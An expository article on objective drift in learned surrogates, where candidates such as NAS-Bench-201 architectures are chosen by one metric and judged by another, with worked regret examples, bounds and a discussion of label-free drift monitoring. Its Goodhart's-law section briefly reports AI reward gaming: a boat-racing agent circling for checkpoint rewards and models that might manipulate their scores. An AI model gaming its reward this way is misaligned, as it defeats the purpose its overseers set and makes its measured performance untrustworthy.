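# Objective drift in learned surrogates: choosing by one metric and deploying against another

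## Surrogates, validation metrics and the choice of a best candidate

A learned surrogate is a statistical model that predicts how good an option will be, so that a person with many options can pick a promising one without testing them all. Chemists use surrogates to decide which compounds to synthesise, and machine-learning engineers use them to decide which neural networks to train. A surrogate learns from options already tested on one metric, but its users may later judge its picks by another. Ma and Zhao (2026) call this change objective drift in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*

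Surrogates exist because candidates, the things to choose among, are much easier to list than to test. A short program can write out millions of chemical formulas or network designs, but testing one of them takes a laboratory synthesis, a quantum-mechanical simulation or a full training run. Such a test is a true evaluation, also called an "oracle call" in the literature. The objective is the metric by which a choice is finally judged.

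### Architectures, and why testing one means training it

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the design of neural networks. An architecture specifies which operations a network applies to its input, in what order, and how the output of one feeds the next. It does not specify the weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside those operations. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running example images through the network and adjusting them to reduce its mistakes. An architecture has no accuracy on its own, so measuring how well it classifies images requires training a network with that architecture and counting its correct answers on images not used in training.

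Training every candidate network takes a lot of computing time. *NAS-Bench-101* (2019) introduced the first large public table of trained architectures, and filling it took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The table covers about 423,000 architectures, so each one took roughly two chip-hours, even though these are small networks for small images. At that rate, training every network is impractical for a search that compares a hundred thousand of them. With the table, a search can look up each architecture's accuracy instead of training it.

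Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a smaller table with more in it. All their architectures share one skeleton: an initial convolution, then three stacks of five identical building blocks called cells, with a downsampling block between stacks, then a classifier. Only the cell varies. It has four nodes, with an edge from every earlier node to every later one, which makes six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations:

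- a 3×3 convolution, which computes each new pixel from a small neighbourhood of old ones with learned weights
- a 1×1 convolution, which does the same from a single pixel position
- 3×3 average pooling, which blurs
- a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged
- "zeroize", which removes the edge

Five options on six edges give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Only 6,466 are structurally distinct, because many cells describe the same network, but Dong and Yang trained all 15,625 on each of three image datasets. Every run used the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). They split each dataset into training, validation and test images. The network learns from the training images, its accuracy on the validation images guides the search, and accuracy on the test images measures the performance of the network the search selects.

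| Dataset | Classes | Image size | Training / validation / test images | Best validation accuracy in the table | ResNet, designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32×32 | 25,000 / 25,000 / 10,000 | 91.61% | 90.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 32×32 | 50,000 / 5,000 / 5,000 | 73.49% | 70.42% |
| ImageNet-16-120 | 120 | 16×16 | 151,700 / 3,000 / 3,000 | 46.77% | 44.53% |

The benchmark is useful here because its table is complete. Whichever cell a method picks, anyone can look up its accuracy and that of the best cell the method passed over. In a live search, nobody learns the second number. The table can be complete only if the space is small. Lopes, Degardin and Alexandre (2023), in *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, list other spaces with $10^{18}$ designs or more. For spaces of that size, benchmark makers train a sample of the designs and fit a surrogate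 to fill in the rest, so a search method tested there is scored on the surrogate's predictions.

Users of NAS-Bench-201 also have to say which accuracies they looked up, because for CIFAR-10 the table includes results from a short 12-epoch training as well as the 200-epoch one. Dong and Yang report a correlation of 0.91 between the two on CIFAR-10. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the short runs to all three datasets in *NATS-Bench*, the benchmark's successor, and judged 12 epochs too few to rank architectures properly. Ma and Zhao's figures probably come from the short training, since they give 89.2 percent as the best CIFAR-10 test accuracy on the benchmark, while Dong and Yang's long runs reach 94.37 percent.

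### From 200 labels to a champion

Now suppose the engineer has no table and a budget of 200 training runs. The engineer draws 200 cells at random, trains them and records the CIFAR-10 validation accuracy of each as its label. Ma and Zhao also gave each surrogate 200 labels in their drift experiment on NAS-Bench-201. Their work is a preprint, and its experiment scripts and data tables were not public when it appeared.

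*Multi-fidelity Neural Architecture Search with Knowledge Distillation* (2020), like Ma and Zhao, encodes each cell as a row of thirty digits. Each of the six edges gets five digits, with a 1 for the operation on that edge and a 0 for each of the other four. Since the skeleton never changes, these digits describe the whole architecture.

The next step is to fit the surrogate to the labelled cells. One common choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the labelled cells by a series of yes-or-no tests (is there a 3×3 convolution on the fourth edge?) and predicts, for a new cell, the average accuracy of the labelled cells with the same answers. Many other models also work. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) compares its own predictor with linear and ridge regression, a plain neural network, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and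 three kinds of graph network. The surrogate in *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026) predicts which of two architectures is better, not their accuracies, which is enough for ranking.

The fitted surrogate can score any of the remaining cells with almost no compute. The engineer draws a fresh pool of N cells, say 100, and scores each one. Only the highest-scoring cell, called the champion, goes on to a full training run.

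Real pools are often much larger. The bi-population algorithm just mentioned uses its surrogate to filter 60,000 architectures. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) scores a pool of 100,000 and then trains the one it picks from scratch, for 600 epochs with each of five random seeds (the seed fixes the random starting weights and the order of the images). The test error is 2.81 percent. This training run was valuable because the paper's other results on that search space rely on a surrogate benchmark, whose accuracies are themselves predictions. Some searches also hedge by testing the ten highest scorers instead of only the top one.

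The labels stay few, and it matters which architectures the engineer happens to sample. *Loss Functions for Predictor-based Neural Architecture Search* (2025) points out that a surrogate may learn more about good designs from a tiny sample that includes several of the best architectures than from a larger sample of mostly poor ones.

How good was the choice? Write $f(x)$ for the true value of candidate $x$ and $\hat{x}$ for the champion of pool $C$. The regret is the true value that the engineer gave up by trusting the scores:

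$$\text{regret} = \max_{x \in C} f(x) - f(\hat{x}).$$

The loss is zero when the champion is the best of the pool. Requiring zero loss would be too strict, so definitions of a good choice usually include a tolerance, $\varepsilon$, which is the largest loss the user is willing to ignore. Ma and Zhao set it at two percentage points of accuracy for NAS-Bench-201 before running their experiments. They counted about 390 cells, 2.5 percent of the total, within that margin of the best. Lopes and colleagues also found that accuracies in the benchmark cluster towards the upper end, more so on the two CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet-16-120, so many good designs differ very little in accuracy.

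### Five candidates and two metrics

A pool of five is small enough to do by hand. The numbers below are invented; each bracket gives the rank within the column.

| Candidate | Surrogate score | True accuracy on CIFAR-10 | True accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1) | 91 (1) | 70 (3) |
| B | 88 (3) | 90 (2) | 73 (1) |
| C | 89 (2) | 88 (3) | 71 (2) |
| D | 84 (4) | 86 (4) | 66 (4) |
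| E | 83 (5) | 80 (5) | 60 (5) |

The engineer fitted the surrogate to CIFAR-10 accuracies. The surrogate ranks A highest, and A is actually the best of the five candidates on CIFAR-10, so the regret there is 0.

People who build surrogates rarely report regret, though. They report how well the scores agree with the true values over all the candidates they tested, and they have three usual ways of putting a number on that. R-squared compares the surrogate's squared errors with those of a lazy forecaster who predicts the average every time:

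$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V},$$

where $E$ adds up the squared gaps between each candidate's score and its true value, and $V$ adds up the squared gaps between each true value and the average of them all. On CIFAR-10 the errors are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 points, and their squares add up to 19. The average accuracy is 87, and the squared distances from it add up to 76. So $R^2 = 1 - 19/76 = 0.75$. A perfect surrogate gets 1, the lazy forecaster gets 0, and there is no floor.

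Spearman's coefficient ignores the values and compares ranks. With $d$ for the difference between a candidate's two ranks and $n$ for the number of candidates, and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

Only B and C have changed places, by one rank each, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Kendall's coefficient $\tau$ takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Five candidates make ten pairs, and the rankings disagree only on B and C, so $\tau = (9 - 1)/10 = 0.8$. Both coefficients range from −1, for a reversed order, to 1, for an identical order.

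Suppose the engineer then deploys the choice on CIFAR-100. The scores are unchanged, so A is still the champion, but two candidates now outperform it. Its regret is 73 − 70 = 3 points, which exceeds a tolerance of two. If B had reached only 71.5, A would still have come third, but its regret of 1.5 points would have been within the tolerance. Knowing a champion's rank is therefore not enough to determine its regret, or vice versa.

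Spearman's coefficient falls to 0.6 and Kendall's to 0.4 when the scores are compared with the CIFAR-100 column. R-squared drops to −16, mostly because of a difference in scale, with the scores near 87 and the CIFAR-100 accuracies near 68. Subtracting the same number from every score would correct most of that drop without changing any choice. Rank coefficients are therefore more suitable for comparing metrics on different scales.

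NAS papers commonly use Kendall's coefficient. *CARL* (2025), which presents a predictor of architecture performance, adopts it because earlier work did. *YOLO-NAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, reports 0.752 on a variant of it and an R-squared of 0.815. *CARL* also follows the field's convention of training the surrogate on validation accuracy and evaluating it on test accuracy. A small change of metric is thus ordinary practice, and hardly anyone remarks on it.

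Even the "true" accuracies in these tables are uncertain, because training is partly random and a second run with another seed gives a somewhat different result. The first release of NAS-Bench-201 held a single run for 6,219 of its cells, two for 1,621 and three for 7,785. Dong and colleagues ranked the top fifth of the architectures by accuracy averaged over several runs, then again by accuracy from a single run picked at random. Kendall's coefficient between the two rankings was about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, 0.70 on CIFAR-100 and 0.77 on ImageNet-16-120, so even a real training run does not exactly reproduce the order of the good architectures. The benchmark's recorded accuracies are exact, but a gap of a few tenths of a point near the top may be luck, which is one more reason to have a tolerance.

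### Other choices of the same form

The closest related problem is choosing hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer fixes before training, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. The candidates are combinations of settings, and a true evaluation is again a training run. When the models are small enough, researchers can evaluate every combination. Ma and Zhao trained one model with all 1,152 combinations on a diabetes dataset and another with all 576 on breast-cancer data.

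Checkpoints are copies of a network saved at different moments of its training. A developer keeps the one that scores best on a quick validation set, and users then judge it on their own work. The candidates can also be training mixtures of web pages, books and code. Training a large model on every possible mixture would take too much compute, so developers fit a predictor to small runs, use it to rank the mixtures, and test the top-ranked one in the large run.

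With chatbots, the pool of candidates may exist for only a few seconds. A language model writes several answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences between answers) scores them, and the user sees the answer with the highest score. A true evaluation would be the judgment of a careful person who checked every answer. For molecules, the score might be the predicted strength of binding to a protein, and the true evaluation would be to synthesize the molecule and test it in a laboratory assay.

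Selecting patients for a care programme fits this pattern less neatly. A health system may score all its patients and offer places to the hundreds who score highest, so it chooses a group rather than a single best candidate. The true evaluation is the programme's effect on each patient, which takes months to observe and is never observed for those who did not get a place.

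## What objective drift is, and how it differs from other shifts

In the pool of five, the surrogate's pick was the best candidate on CIFAR-10 and three points short of the best on CIFAR-100, though nobody had touched the surrogate or the pool. An exact definition of this change needs three quantities for each candidate $x$:

- $s(x)$, the surrogate's score
- $f_A(x)$, the true value on the old objective, which supplied the surrogate's labels
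- $f_B(x)$, the true value on the new objective, by which people now judge the choice

From here on the letters A and B stand for metrics, no longer for candidates.

Objective drift occurs when $f_B$ replaces $f_A$ while the scores, the source of the candidates and the pool size $N$ stay the same. Ma and Zhao point out that every pool keeps the same champion, because the champion depends only on the scores. The champion's regret can still change, because its value and the best value in the pool now both come from $f_B$, and the best of the other candidates may be one that was mediocre under $f_A$.

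Three quantities make three pairs, and people often quote a figure for one pair as if it described another.

| Comparison | What it measures | What it requires | Spearman's coefficient in the pool of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ with $f_A$ | how well the surrogate learned its original metric | spare labels on A | 0.9 |
| $f_A$ with $f_B$ | how similarly the two metrics rank candidates, whatever the surrogate | the same candidates tested on both | 0.7 |
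| $s$ with $f_B$ | how well the old scores rank candidates on the new metric | labels on B | 0.6 |

A surrogate's validation figure usually compares $s$ with $f_A$. It remains correct after the objective changes, but it no longer describes how people use the surrogate. An engineer who defends the switch by saying the two datasets "correlate well" is comparing $f_A$ with $f_B$, which leaves the surrogate out. Only the last row compares the scores in use with the metric in use, and the engineer often has no labels for that comparison.

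### Changes to the candidates or the surrogate

The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) uses "virtual drift" for a change in which inputs appear, and "real drift" for a change in the outcome for a given input. If the input is a candidate and the outcome is its true value, objective drift is a case of real drift. It deserves its own name mainly because it often happens when somebody changes the definition of the outcome, whereas real drift usually happens when the world changes and the definition stays fixed.

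In candidate drift, the reverse case, the metric stays the same and the supply of candidates changes. Ma and Zhao produced it in a separate experiment by mixing extra weak architectures (cells with at least two of their six edges removed) into the pools. Each cell kept its score and accuracy, but the pools had different members and so could have different champions.

Covariate shift is the general statistical term for a change in a predictor's inputs that leaves the outcome for any given input alone. Candidate drift is a covariate shift in the surrogate's inputs, but the term also applies where nobody is choosing anything. Suppose a hospital's risk model moves to a town with older patients. A patient of a given age and history has the same risk as before, and there are simply more old patients. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate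 Shift*, estimate a model's error rates in such a new population without true outcomes from it. They assume that the expected outcome for a given input is the same in both places:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}(Y \mid X = x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}(Y \mid X = x).$$

They then reweight the old data by how much more common each kind of input is in the new population. Under objective drift, this equation no longer holds. Objective drift also leaves every kind of candidate as common as before, so all the weights equal one and reweighting the candidates has no effect.

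Retraining changes the surrogate's scores and therefore the champions. Ma and Zhao used the same procedure to fit two ridge regressions (linear models with a penalty on large coefficients) that predict which settings of a breast-cancer classifier work best. On random candidates, the two models over-predicted by more than the tolerance 24.7 and 25.2 percent of the time. On the champions of pools of 1,000, one model never did so and the other always did. A routine refit can replace a reliable surrogate with an unreliable one even when the objective and the candidates stay the same.

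The user may not know about the replacement if the surrogate is a language model that a company serves over the internet. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", where the provider keeps the model but changes its safety filters or default settings, from "product drift", where the provider serves a different model under the old name. In both cases the name stays the same and the responses include no notice of the change. The engineer can check for such changes with little effort by scoring the same list of candidates every week. A change in the scores beyond their usual random variation suggests that the surrogate has changed. Objective drift would not affect these scores.

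### Goodhart's law and other faults of a fixed metric

A choice can also disappoint when the surrogate, the candidates and the objective are all unchanged. This can happen when engineers use a validation set too often, which Ma and Zhao list among the known hazards of tuning hyperparameters. Suppose 500 networks all have a true accuracy of 90 percent and an engineer measures each on the same 1,000 images. Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the errors were independent, the luckiest network would look nearly three points better than it is. Testing it on new images of the same kind would reveal this error but not objective drift, because under objective drift the measurements on the old metric are correct.

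A metric may also be wrong from the start. *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates* (Jiang, Adigun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search engine that learns from clicks, which are easy to collect, when its owner wants results that users rate as good. As under objective drift, the engineer chooses by one metric and cares about another. But the search engine's checks never matched its purpose, whereas a surrogate after objective drift has a sound record on the old metric, which makes it easy to trust. Jiang and colleagues collect a small set of true labels and use it to adjust the training. The equivalent for a surrogate would be to compute new scores and choose new champions.

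Goodhart's law is about pressure on an imperfect metric. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, apply the idea to any system that people improve by means of a metric, up to the point where further optimisation is useless or harmful. They distinguish four mechanisms:

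- Regressional: a score is the true value plus an error, so the highest scorers tend to have lucky errors as well as high values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) concludes that anyone who selects on an imperfectly correlated proxy should expect some disappointment.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches candidates unlike the ones on which the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* finds this especially worrying because weak selection may give no warning of it.
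- Causal: the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting by its scores yields longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: the system under selection manipulates the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this of the models in its experiments, but thought it plausible that stronger ones would do it.

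The harm this pressure does depends on the rare, very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines the metric as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. When the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law has only a very weak effect. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, extreme scores come mostly from extreme errors, and $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. It models optimisation as keeping only the cases with $M > m$ and raising $m$, which for a surrogate corresponds roughly to enlarging the pool. In the strong case, the average goal value $\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m]$ falls towards its minimum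 as $m$ rises.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since any proxy for complex human preferences leaves many things out. It gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent kept circling to collect rewards at checkpoints and never finished the race. The argument relies on nobody being able to observe the tail of the discrepancy in advance, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't establish that thick tails are typical.

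Goodhart's law can apply even when the proxy and the goal stay the same. The problem comes from stronger selection pressure, for instance when the engineer screens 100,000 candidates instead of 100, and going back to 100 restores the old results. Under objective drift, the goal changes even if the engineer screens 100 candidates throughout, so changing the pool size can't undo it. The two problems can combine. If the scores fit the new metric worse than they fitted the old one, a pool size that used to be harmless may be too large.

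### Hard cases

If B is just A multiplied by ten, regret and tolerance both grow tenfold, and the same choices stay within tolerance. A curved rescaling can change which choices do. For example, suppose A is accuracy and B is the number of images a network classifies per mistake. Going from 98 to 99 percent accuracy raises B from 50 to 100, while going from 90 to 91 percent raises it only from 10 to about 11. The best candidate in a pool is still the best, but a tolerance of two accuracy points has no single equivalent on the new scale, so a champion that used to be close enough may no longer be. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choices stay within the tolerance in every possible pool exactly when, for any two candidates whose true values differ by more than the tolerance, it gives the better one the higher score. A rescaling that keeps the order is therefore harmless when the tolerance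 is zero, but with a positive tolerance, a curved one changes which pairs differ by more than the tolerance.

A new threshold can enter in two places. The first is as a pass mark on the old metric, so that $f_B(x)$ is 1 for accuracies of at least $t$ and 0 otherwise. The five candidates had CIFAR-10 accuracies of 91, 90, 88, 86 and 80 percent. With a pass mark of 85 percent, four of them are equally good, so the choice hardly matters. With a pass mark of 90.5 percent, choosing the 90 percent candidate is a failure, even though its regret of one point was within the old tolerance. This is objective drift by the definition, but it takes little work to handle because the engineer can compute every new value from the recorded accuracies.

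The threshold may also apply to the candidates' outputs. Suppose the candidates are trained classifiers that give each patient a probability of disease, and doctors follow up everyone above a cut-off. The metric is the share of sick patients who score above it. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 can change which classifier is best. The old shares aren't enough to work out the new ones, so the engineer has to compute them from the stored probabilities.

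A resource limit, such as a maximum running time on a phone, can produce either objective drift or candidate drift, depending on when the engineer applies it. Suppose the champion of the five is too slow. If the engineer applies the limit only when judging the choice, the surrogate still picks the same champion, which is now worthless. This is objective drift. If the engineer removes slow networks before choosing, the pool changes, which is candidate drift. The surrogate then picks the candidate with 88 percent, two points below the best one left. The second procedure is clearly better here, and it only requires measuring running time, which usually takes much less computation than training.

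Correcting a test set's labels changes the metric, but the change is easy to overlook because the metric keeps its name. If the maintainers of a test set of 10,000 images correct 300 labels, a trained network's accuracy can change by at most three percentage points. But the best architectures on NAS-Bench-201 differ by tenths of a point, so their ranking may well change. The old metric was wrong from the start, and objective drift happens when the labels are corrected. Later sections cover such revisions in named benchmarks.

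The last case is the same metric on another population, for example the accuracy of a skin-cancer classifier in a second hospital. Here the answer depends on whose inputs one means. A classifier's accuracy is an average over patients,

$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\,[q(x, u)],$$

where $q(x,u)$ is 1 if classifier $x$ is right about patient $u$ and 0 if it is wrong. The population $P$ is part of the definition of $f$. For a single classifier, a new mix of patients is covariate shift. For the engineer who is choosing among classifiers, it is objective drift, because the candidates are the same and their true values have changed. Shi and colleagues make the underlying point that error rates can differ between populations even when each kind of patient has the same chance of disease in both. If that chance really is stable, reweighting the patients (the candidates' inputs, not the surrogate's)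 can recover some of the new values from old labels.

### Why monitoring the inputs does not reveal it

Companies often monitor a predictive model by comparing its current inputs and scores with those from a reference period. A surrogate's inputs are descriptions of candidates, such as the thirty digits that encode a cell. Every monitor of this kind computes a statistic from pairs $(x, s(x))$ of an input and its score. Objective drift doesn't change the distribution of these pairs, so the monitor raises an alarm as often as it would without drift. A more sensitive statistic wouldn't help, because the pairs contain no information about the new objective.

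*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) gives the general rule that a detector without labels can find virtual drift, or a mixture of virtual and real drift, but not real drift alone. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that people use such detectors anyway because they assume inputs and outcomes often change together. But a deliberate change of metric gives no reason to expect the inputs to change too.

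Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested the case on 1.37 million loans from the Lending Club credit dataset. He monitored the loan features, the model's scores, and the entropy and confidence of its predictions. When he altered the features, the population stability index, which compares how cases are distributed across the same bins in two periods, rose by as much as 1.84. Industry commonly treats a value above 0.2 as drift. When he altered only the relation between features and outcomes, every monitor showed a difference of exactly zero in every time window. Solozobov calls this a structural verification, which is fair, since the monitors used the same data both times. Input monitors also raise false alarms. He cites work by Eck and colleagues on deployed supply-chain models, in which every statistical test for drift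 was highly significant but none of the results mattered in practice.

Labels on the old metric do not solve the problem. A team that retests its champions on CIFAR-10 every month will keep getting the same good results after its users have moved to CIFAR-100. Only true evaluations on the new objective can reveal the difference, and they may come late. Solozobov puts the wait for true outcomes at 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit.

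A change of population is a partial exception. An engineer who monitors the patients as well as the list of classifiers may notice that the second hospital's patients are older. That is evidence that the objective may have changed, but it doesn't show whether the champion is still a good choice.

Objective drift often doesn't need a detector, because someone decided to change the objective. If a lender switches from judging its models by defaults to judging them by profit, the date of the change will be in the meeting minutes. The risk is that the people who maintain the surrogate never hear about it.

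What users want can change without anyone telling the company that serves them. Suppose a company picks chatbot answers with a reward model fitted to the ratings of people who wanted quick summaries. Over a year, more of its users start copying the answers into letters to landlords and insurers, where a missing qualification can cost them money. If they also ask different questions, an input monitor may raise an alarm, but it will have detected only the change in questions, not the new standard for a good answer. If they ask the same questions, the logs of questions and scores can look normal, and the company will find out only by asking current users to rate the answers again.

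## When a choice made on one metric is good on another

When the objective changes from metric A to metric B, how much the surrogate's picks could lose under B depends on how well the surrogate picks under A and how badly a good pick under A can do under B. Measuring the first factor requires only the scores and metric A.

### Where regret comes from

Write $f$ for whichever objective is in force, $x^*$ for the best candidate in the pool and $\hat{x}$ for the champion. Adding and subtracting their scores splits the regret into three brackets:

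$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) = [f(x^*) - s(x^*)] + [s(x^*) - s(\hat{x})] + [s(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x})].$$

The first bracket is how much the surrogate underestimates the best candidate, and the last is how much it overestimates the champion. The middle bracket is never positive, because no candidate has a higher surrogate score than the champion. Regret is therefore at most the sum of the other two. Ma and Zhao credit this result to Jin and colleagues, and a version for averages to Smith and Winkler.

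In the pool of five, judged on CIFAR-100, the champion has a score of 90 and an accuracy of 70, while the best candidate has a score of 88 and an accuracy of 73. The brackets are −15, −2 and 20, which add up to the regret of 3. If the engineer subtracts 20 from every score to allow for the difference in scale, the brackets become 5, −2 and 0, and the sum is still 3. Overestimating every candidate by 20 points is therefore harmless, and the regret arises because the score overestimates the champion by 20 points but the best candidate by only 15.

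The formula includes only two candidates' errors, so a surrogate can be badly wrong about most of a pool and still choose well. But nobody knows beforehand which two candidates those will be. Regret is at most 2δ if every error lies between −δ and δ after the same constant is subtracted from all of them. To keep regret within two points this way, the surrogate would have to predict every accuracy to within one point, apart from that constant.

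Ma and Zhao also give a one-sided version. If the surrogate never overestimates a candidate by more than $\tau$, the champion's true value is at least its score minus $\tau$. However, the pool may still contain a much better candidate that the surrogate underestimated.

### The order criterion

Shifting or stretching the scores changes the errors but not the choice, so an exact condition for good choices must depend on how the scores order the candidates. Ma and Zhao's condition, discussed earlier with rescaled metrics, is that $s(x) > s(y)$ for every pair with $f(x) - f(y) > \varepsilon$. Regret stays within $\varepsilon$ on every possible pool if and only if this condition holds.

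If the condition holds, the champion of any pool falls short of the best candidate by at most $\varepsilon$. If the shortfall were larger, the best candidate would score higher than the champion, and no candidate does.

Now suppose the condition fails for some pair, so that $x$ is better than $y$ by more than $\varepsilon$ but $y$ scores at least as high. If the pool contains only $x$ and $y$, the surrogate picks $y$ when $y$ scores higher and may pick it when the scores tie. Whenever it picks $y$, the regret exceeds $\varepsilon$.

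On CIFAR-100, the surrogate puts three pairs from the pool of five candidates in the wrong order: those scoring 73 and 71, 73 and 70, and 71 and 70. Of these, only 73 and 70 differ by more than the two-point tolerance. The five candidates can form 31 different pools, and the regret exceeds two points in exactly the eight that contain both 73 and 70.

A guarantee for every possible pool is demanding, because a single bad pair among the roughly 122 million pairs of cells in NAS-Bench-201 breaks it, even though a random pool of 100 contains any given pair only about once in 25,000 draws. Ma and Zhao therefore also give a probabilistic version. Let $q_{\text{inv}}$ be the probability that, of two candidates drawn at random, the first is better than the second by more than $\varepsilon$ but does not score higher. The regret in a random pool of size $N$ then exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability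 at most $N(N-1)\,q_{\text{inv}}$. To keep this bound below 10 percent for pools of 100, $q_{\text{inv}}$ has to be at most about one in 100,000.

### From the surrogate to A, and from A to B

Under objective drift the scores follow A, and A follows B, each with some slippage. It is tempting to apply the order criterion to each link separately, but that isn't quite enough. Suppose the surrogate correctly orders every pair more than $\varepsilon_A$ apart on A. It may order closer pairs either way. A pair that is far apart on B is then safe only if A also separates it by more than $\varepsilon_A$, in the same direction:

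$$f_B(x) - f_B(y) > \varepsilon_B \;\Rightarrow\; f_A(x) - f_A(y) > \varepsilon_A \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) > s(y).$$

Suppose one network has an accuracy of 90.1% on A and 75% on B, and another has 90.0% on A and 70% on B. The network with the higher accuracy on A is also the better one on B. But a surrogate that predicts accuracy on A to within one point can still rank the two in the wrong order, and choosing the network it ranks first would then lose five points on B.

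The second link has its own measure. For a pool $C$, let $w(e)$ be the largest loss on B among the candidates within $e$ of the best on A:

$$w(e) = \max\Big\{\max_{y \in C} f_B(y) - f_B(x) \;:\; x \in C,\; f_A(x) \ge \max_{y \in C} f_A(y) - e\Big\}.$$

If the champion's regret on A is at most $e$, the champion is one of these candidates, so its regret on B is at most $w(e)$. This is the tightest bound possible from the regret on A alone, because a surrogate could have picked whichever of these candidates has the largest regret on B. Since the decomposition bounds $e$ in terms of the errors on A, those errors also bound the regret on B.

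The invented pool below has several near-ties on A. The last column is the running maximum of the losses on B, which equals $w(e)$ at that row's distance.

| Candidate | Value on A | Distance from best on A | Value on B | Loss on B | $w(e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0 | 0 | 71.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 0.2 | 72.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 93.7 | 0.3 | 66.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 93.1 | 0.9 | 73.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
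| 5 | 91.5 | 2.5 | 70.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 88.0 | 6.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

Even a perfect surrogate for A loses two points on B here, because $w(0) = 2$. A regret of 0.3 on A, which most engineers would ignore, allows a loss of seven points on B. Reducing the surrogate's worst regret on A from two points to half a point would not reduce this bound. Candidate 3 causes the jump from two to seven. Without it, $w(e)$ would stay at 2 until $e$ reached 2.5.

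The loss also depends on which metric is used to make the choice. A choice within two points of the best on B loses at most 0.9 points on A, but one within two points of the best on A can lose seven on B.

Computing $w(e)$ requires true evaluations on B for every near-tie on A and for the best candidate on B, which may not be among them. Ma and Zhao count about 390 cells within two points of the best on CIFAR-10, so a random pool of 100 contains two or three of them on average, few enough to test on B. This suggests that it is better to test a shortlist on B and keep the winner. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) measures how well this works for training datasets. Its top-$k$ regret is the gap between the best dataset of all and the best of the $k$ that a small model ranks highest, with the large model tuned separately on each dataset. In the pool of six, a shortlist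 taken in the order of A has a regret of 2.0 with one candidate, 0.5 with two, and zero with four.

### Transfer between standard metrics

For some pairs of metrics, the definitions alone settle part of the question. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, study metrics for programs that score items, for example a recommender that scores films for a viewer. Each item is either relevant or not, and $\eta$ is the probability that it is relevant. They define a regret transfer function,

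$$\Psi_{A \to B}(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\text{Regret}_B(g) : \text{Regret}_A(g) \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $g$ ranges over the available scoring functions. This is $w(e)$ with scoring functions as the candidates. The regret here is relative to the best achievable expected value of the metric.

They sort the metrics into three classes:

- Pointwise metrics grade items one at a time. Accuracy is one, and so is precision@k, the share of relevant items among the top $k$.
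- Pairwise metrics grade the order of pairs. The main one is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random relevant item scores above a random irrelevant one.
- Listwise metrics give more credit for relevant items near the top. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) credits a relevant item at rank $i$ with $1/\log_2(i+1)$ and divides the total by that of a perfect ranking.

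A metric's Bayes-optimal set contains the scoring functions that no other can beat in expectation. If the optimal set of A lies inside that of B, every scoring function that is optimal for A is also optimal for B. A scoring function is optimal for accuracy if it scores items with $\eta$ over one half above a threshold and items with $\eta$ under one half below it. To be optimal for AUC and NDCG, it has to rank all the items by $\eta$. A function that does this is also optimal for accuracy, given a suitable threshold, but one that is optimal for accuracy can still misorder items on the same side of the threshold.

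Suppose two items have $\eta$ of 0.9 and 0.6, and a program gives them scores of 0.7 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, it predicts that both are relevant, and no program can do better on accuracy. But it ranks them in the wrong order, so its regret on AUC is positive. In the terms above, $w(0) > 0$ from accuracy to AUC, so improving accuracy can't guarantee zero regret on AUC.

In the reverse transfer, from AUC to accuracy, good AUC doesn't guarantee good accuracy if the deployed system has a fixed cut-off. A program can order every item perfectly but give them all scores above 0.5, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 labels every item relevant. In their argument about optimal sets, Pu and colleagues instead let the threshold move with the scores.

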